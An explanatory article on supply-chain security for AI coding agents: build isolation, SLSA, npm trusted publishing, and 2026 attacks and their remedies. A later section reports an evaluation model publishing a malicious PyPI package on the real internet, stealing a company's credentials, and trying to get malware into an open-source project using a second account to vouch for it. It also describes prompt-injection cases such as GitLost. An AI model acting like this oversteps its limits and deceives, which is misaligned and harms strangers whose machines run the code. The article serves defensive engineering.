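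Attackers use both prompt injection and code that runs during installation or import. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security examined suspicious components found between July and October 2026. Among the MCP servers it flagged, 22 percent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16 percent ran code during installation or import. Among the flagged skills, 26 percent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none ran code during installation or import. These percentages cover only components that Ox Security flagged, so they don't show how common either method is overall.

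A sandbox has the opposite weakness, because it can't check whether a permitted action serves the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a misled agent that can send private data in a plausible message because its sandbox permits outgoing email. In the online shop, the sandbox may have to let the agent push code to GitHub. If a hostile comment persuades the agent to push a private file to a public repository, the sandbox won't block the push, because it allows the program, the server and the login. A rule that follows the data could block it, because the file carries a label listing who may read it.

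Chu argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack at another. But a sandbox can still limit the harm from an attack it can't detect. If hostile text leads the agent to install a malicious package, for example, the sandbox can keep the package's code away from the publishing token.

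## How can the users of an agent's builds be protected?

Even if a sandbox keeps a malicious date package away from the shop developer's publishing token, the package could change the shop's source code. If the shop releases that code, its customers will run it on their own machines, outside the sandbox. A project should therefore treat whatever an agent's job produces as untrusted until a separate job has checked it.

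### Four jobs instead of one

The online shop could split the work among four build jobs. Each starts on a fresh machine, and they share no cache or workspace.

1. The agent job edits the code, installs packages and runs tests. It holds no secrets. It hands over only a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove. The build service discards everything else, including installed packages and compiled files.
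2. The checking job reads the patch as text and runs none of it. An ordinary program rejects any patch that contains compiled files or changes the build service's job definitions, and flags new dependencies and install scripts. A person then reviews the change before it reaches the main branch.
3. The rebuild job takes the reviewed source from the main branch, downloads the dependencies listed in the lockfile and builds the package. It has no credential for publishing.
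4. The release job uploads the finished package to npm. Only this job can publish, and it runs no code from the project, its dependencies or the agent job.

A poisoned cache entry, the likely route into Cline's release job, couldn't get through this pipeline. But if the newer date package is malicious, the reviewer may see only a changed version number. The package's code then runs in the rebuild job, where there is no token to steal but it can alter the shop's package, which the release job then publishes. Splitting the jobs protects the publishing credential better than the software, so the shop still needs pins, waiting periods and scanners.

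SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes a job in the openapi-react-query-codegen project that downloaded an outsider's proposed code and installed that code's dependencies, all with permission to publish to npm. Any GitHub user could start the job with a comment. Installing and publishing in separate jobs would have kept the outsider's install script away from that permission, although the project would still have been publishing unreviewed test versions.

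### What SLSA requires of a build

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering on its way from source code to user. At Level 1 of its build track, a package has a record of how it was built. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs that record. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot influence another, even within the same project, and that the build steps cannot reach the signing key.

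Level 3 also requires that a build be unable to put false entries into a cache that another build uses, and that a build's output be the same with or without the cache. Cline's setup violated the first requirement because its triage job could write to the cache that its release job used.

Even a cache whose entries nobody can overwrite may be unsafe. Nx's *Build Cache Poisoning via Untrusted Pull Requests* describes a race between build jobs for the main branch and for an outsider's proposed change. If both contain the same source files, they use the same cache slot, and whichever job finishes first fills it. If the outsider's job finishes first and stores a tampered file, the main branch uses that file. Hashing doesn't help, because the file was already malicious when the build tool hashed it. Letting outsiders' jobs read the trusted cache but never write to it could prevent this.

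A hermetic build goes further and runs, roughly speaking, without network access. SLSA lists this only as a possible future requirement, because it would require substantial changes to build services and individual builds. Fluid Attacks' *SLSA compliance* describes the company's hermetic builds, which may download a file only if the build definition gives the file's expected hash. If the hash is missing, the build gets no network connection, and if the file doesn't match the hash, the build fails.

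A build is reproducible if the same inputs always produce bit-for-bit identical output. Two independent services can then build the same source and compare the results.

| Measure | Attack it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated builds | One job leaves files or programs behind that change another job's build | Hostile code in the source or a dependency |
| Separate caches | An untrusted job fills a cache entry that the release job uses | A hostile file that the release job accepts on purpose |
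| Hermetic builds | A build step downloads code that the project hasn't listed | A malicious package whose hash is in the lockfile |
| Reproducible builds, compared independently | Someone tampers with one build machine | Hostile source or dependencies, which produce the same malicious package on every machine |

SLSA rates each package separately from its dependencies, so a Level 3 build of the shop could contain a date package with no record of its origin. The ratings are separate so that a project can reach a level even if its dependencies haven't.

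### How GitHub separates an agent's writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running coding agents on GitHub's build service, uses a similar division. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent can read the repository but can't change it. The system stores the agent's requests to open issues or propose code changes. After the agent finishes, ordinary software checks each request against the project's rules, such as a maximum of three proposed changes per run, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses. Separate jobs with narrow write permissions then carry out the remaining requests.

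GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes another check before those jobs start: a second model scans the agent's output for leaked secrets and malicious code. By default, this scan uses the same AI engine as the agent, so the two may share weaknesses. The write limits are more dependable because they apply regardless of either model's output.

This design covers the route from the agent to the repository, which matches the shop's agent and checking jobs. The project still has to review the proposed change, rebuild the package and release it safely. Projects can also bypass the separation, because GitHub lets them add custom jobs and direct write permissions.

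Controlling an agent's writes doesn't protect private data if the agent can read too much. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, Noma Security demonstrated this in July 2026 with an attack it called GitLost. The attack used a public issue to steer an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments. The agent was already allowed to post comments, so it needed no further permission to publish what it had read.

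### What a valid attestation proves

Trusted publishing replaces the stored npm token. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and job definition file may publish a package. When that job runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes. npm revoked its old permanent tokens in December 2025, but The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) notes that developers could still create 90-day tokens that skip two-factor authentication.

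A package published this way also gets a provenance attestation, a signed record of its source and build. This helps against a thief who uploads a package from a laptop, because they can't produce an attestation from the project's own release job. But four attacks in 2026 produced malicious packages with valid attestations.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* reports that on June 1 an attacker published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages within 72 seconds. Proulx's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the attacker used a compromised maintainer's account to create temporary branches, each with its own release job. npm checked the repository and the job definition's filename, and both were correct. The attestation recorded the temporary branch, but nobody checked it. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting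 that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* notes that GitHub's identity token also includes the branch, but npm's default settings don't require a particular branch.

Checking the branch wouldn't have caught the malicious release of keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that on August 4 an attacker took over the project's GitHub account and pushed malicious code directly to the main branch. The release contained a worm that collected publishing tokens from build machines and spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours.

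In September an attacker used the same kind of access against dforge-mcp, an MCP server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, the attacker changed the release job so that any push to the main branch would start it, and 14 minutes later changed it again so that it could publish unattended. The malicious code ran only when someone started the server, so turning off install scripts wouldn't have stopped it. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, concluded that provenance shows where an artefact was built but not whether its source was trustworthy.

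The remaining case resembles Cline's. According to the blog Security Horror (2026), the genuine release job of TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, restored a poisoned cache and published malicious packages.

| Attack | What the attacker controlled | What the attestation correctly recorded |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May | Files in a build cache | The project's own release job on the main branch |
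| Red Hat, June | A maintainer's account | A release job on a temporary branch |
| keyv, August | The project's GitHub account | A malicious commit on the main branch |
| dforge-mcp, September | Permission to push to the main branch | The attacker's commit |

Each case needs a different additional control. Keeping caches out of release jobs addresses TanStack's problem, and accepting releases only from a protected branch addresses Red Hat's. The keyv and dforge-mcp projects needed a rule that a second person must approve every change to the main branch, including changes to the release job.

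### When the trusted repository changes hands

Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a flaw in trusted publishing that Bloom Security found and named SlugFest. npm identified a trusted repository by its name. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could register the abandoned name, add a job definition with the right filename and publish new versions of the package without stealing a credential. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm didn't check that number.

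Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package and repositories. The resulting release had a valid attestation that named the attacker's repository. Since that repository had taken over the expected name, a user who compared only names would not have noticed the substitution.

More than 1,500 packages were exposed. Together they had over a million downloads a month, an average of only several hundred each, so they were mostly minor packages. But *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of them. Bloom also estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting indirect dependencies. The exposed packages weren't necessarily malicious, and nobody knows whether an attacker ever used the flaw.

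Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced a fix on October 2. An unused trusted publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub hasn't said whether it did the same for configurations already in use before October, so maintainers who have renamed or moved a repository should check their settings with `npm trust list`.

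### wfx-loot

An attacker with a stolen GitHub credential can also reach a package's users through the project's own automation. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* reports that the security company Aikido discovered wfx-loot, a campaign that began on November 10, 2026. The attacker used 4,837 compromised accounts to open test changes in 61,764 repositories. In more than 1,800 repositories, malware then ran in a build job and sent out the job's secrets and cloud credentials.

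Some projects publish a new version automatically whenever their code changes, which is how the malware got into two published packages. One was neuronai-studio, a PHP package, and Aikido advises treating any machine that installed or opened the affected version as compromised. The other was docker-env, a Go module. Its malware was only in a job definition file, which Go never runs when it builds the module. The known harm to package users is therefore small compared with the theft from build jobs. But at least 50 of the compromised users appear to publish packages, so their stolen credentials could lead to more malicious releases.

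The attacker usually reversed the change within a minute and deleted the job's logs, so a clean main branch today doesn't prove that a release built earlier was clean. The malware could also forge passing test results, so branch protection that relied only on automated checks didn't stop it. The shop's pipeline would also require a person's approval.

In some cloud accounts, replacing every stolen secret didn't end the attacker's access. In Amazon's cloud, the malware changed permissions so that any customer's account could use one of the victim's roles. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, it added credentials that let jobs in the compromised repository sign in. These credentials work much like trusted publishing, with no stored password or token for the victim to replace.

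### When the agent publishes the package

An agent can also release a harmful package without an outside attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 did this during a hacking exercise. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected. The model found a fictional company's instructions to install a Python package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it.

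The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automated security removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent out that company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, but it then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A rule that relied on the model to recognise dangerous actions would therefore have failed. Blocking uploads to PyPI at the network level would have stopped the package from being published. Withholding a publishing token wouldn't have been enough, because the model registered its own PyPI account.

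The UK's AI Security Institute saw a related attempt in its own tests. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that an agent running the same model spent 34 hours trying to get malware accepted into a real project, and used a second account to vouch for the code. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the project's release job would have passed the malware on to everyone who downloaded the installers. A bystander read the code and publicly warned about it, and the maintainer rejected the change.

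Both times, Mythos 5 was working on a hacking task without the safeguards of public products, so these cases don't show how often an ordinary coding agent would do the same. But publishing needs stricter limits than most actions, because strangers' machines may run a package within minutes, and withdrawing it doesn't undo what it did there. An agent may prepare a release, but a person should approve it. The agent's network should also allow downloads from registries but block uploads and the creation of new accounts. Approval would also help against stolen credentials. At Red Hat, a maintainer would have received 32 unexpected approval requests before any package was published.

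### After a bad release

If version 4.2.1 of the shop's package turns out to be malicious, the maintainers should first disable the release job so that the attacker can't publish again while they investigate. They then need to find out when the attacker first had access and which credentials each job could reach from then on. Copies of the logs outside GitHub are valuable here, since wfx-loot often left no trace except a missing number in the list of job runs.

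Next, the maintainers withdraw the release. Deprecating it, as Cline did, produces a warning, but a project whose lockfile names that version can still install it. Removing it from the registry prevents new downloads, though copies may remain in companies' internal registries and build caches. The maintainers should also publish a clean version with a higher number, as Red Hat's did for all 32 packages, so that users who request the latest version get safe code.

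Finding the affected users is harder, because a download count doesn't identify anyone. The maintainers have to publish an advisory with the malicious version numbers and the hours when they were available, so that users can search their own lockfiles and build logs. No advisory for the dforge-mcp attack had appeared in the main vulnerability databases when CloudSEK published its report 11 days later, so a scanner that relied on those databases would have reported nothing. Users can't rely on attestations instead, because SLSA requires only a best effort at listing a build's dependencies. If an affected user is a build job that can publish packages, the maintainers of those packages have to start the same investigation.

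The registry can sometimes help protect users. In September 2025, attackers stole PyPI publishing tokens from build jobs on GitHub. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) reports that PyPI cancelled all the affected tokens and emailed the maintainers, apparently before the attackers had used any of the tokens on PyPI.

The maintainers must also confirm that each kind of access has really ended.

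| Access the attacker may have | What can go wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| An npm token | The maintainers revoke the wrong one, as Cline did | Make a harmless request with the old token and confirm that npm refuses it |
| Trusted publishing | The attacker still controls the repository or the release job | Compare npm's list of trusted publishers with the real repository, and review the job definition |
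| Amazon's cloud | The attacker has created new keys or opened a role to other accounts | List all keys, and read which accounts each role accepts |
| Microsoft's Azure cloud | The attacker has added a credential that accepts the repository's jobs | List these credentials for every application, and delete unfamiliar ones |

Malicious files left in the repository need the same attention. In October 2026, a month before wfx-loot, a campaign called GhostAction added credential-stealing jobs to many GitHub repositories. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the jobs were disguised as security audits. Help Net Security writes that accounts hit by GhostAction were significantly more likely to be hit by wfx-loot, which was probably the work of a different attacker. More than 100 repositories still contained GhostAction's job files, and the attacker behind wfx-loot inserted it into them.
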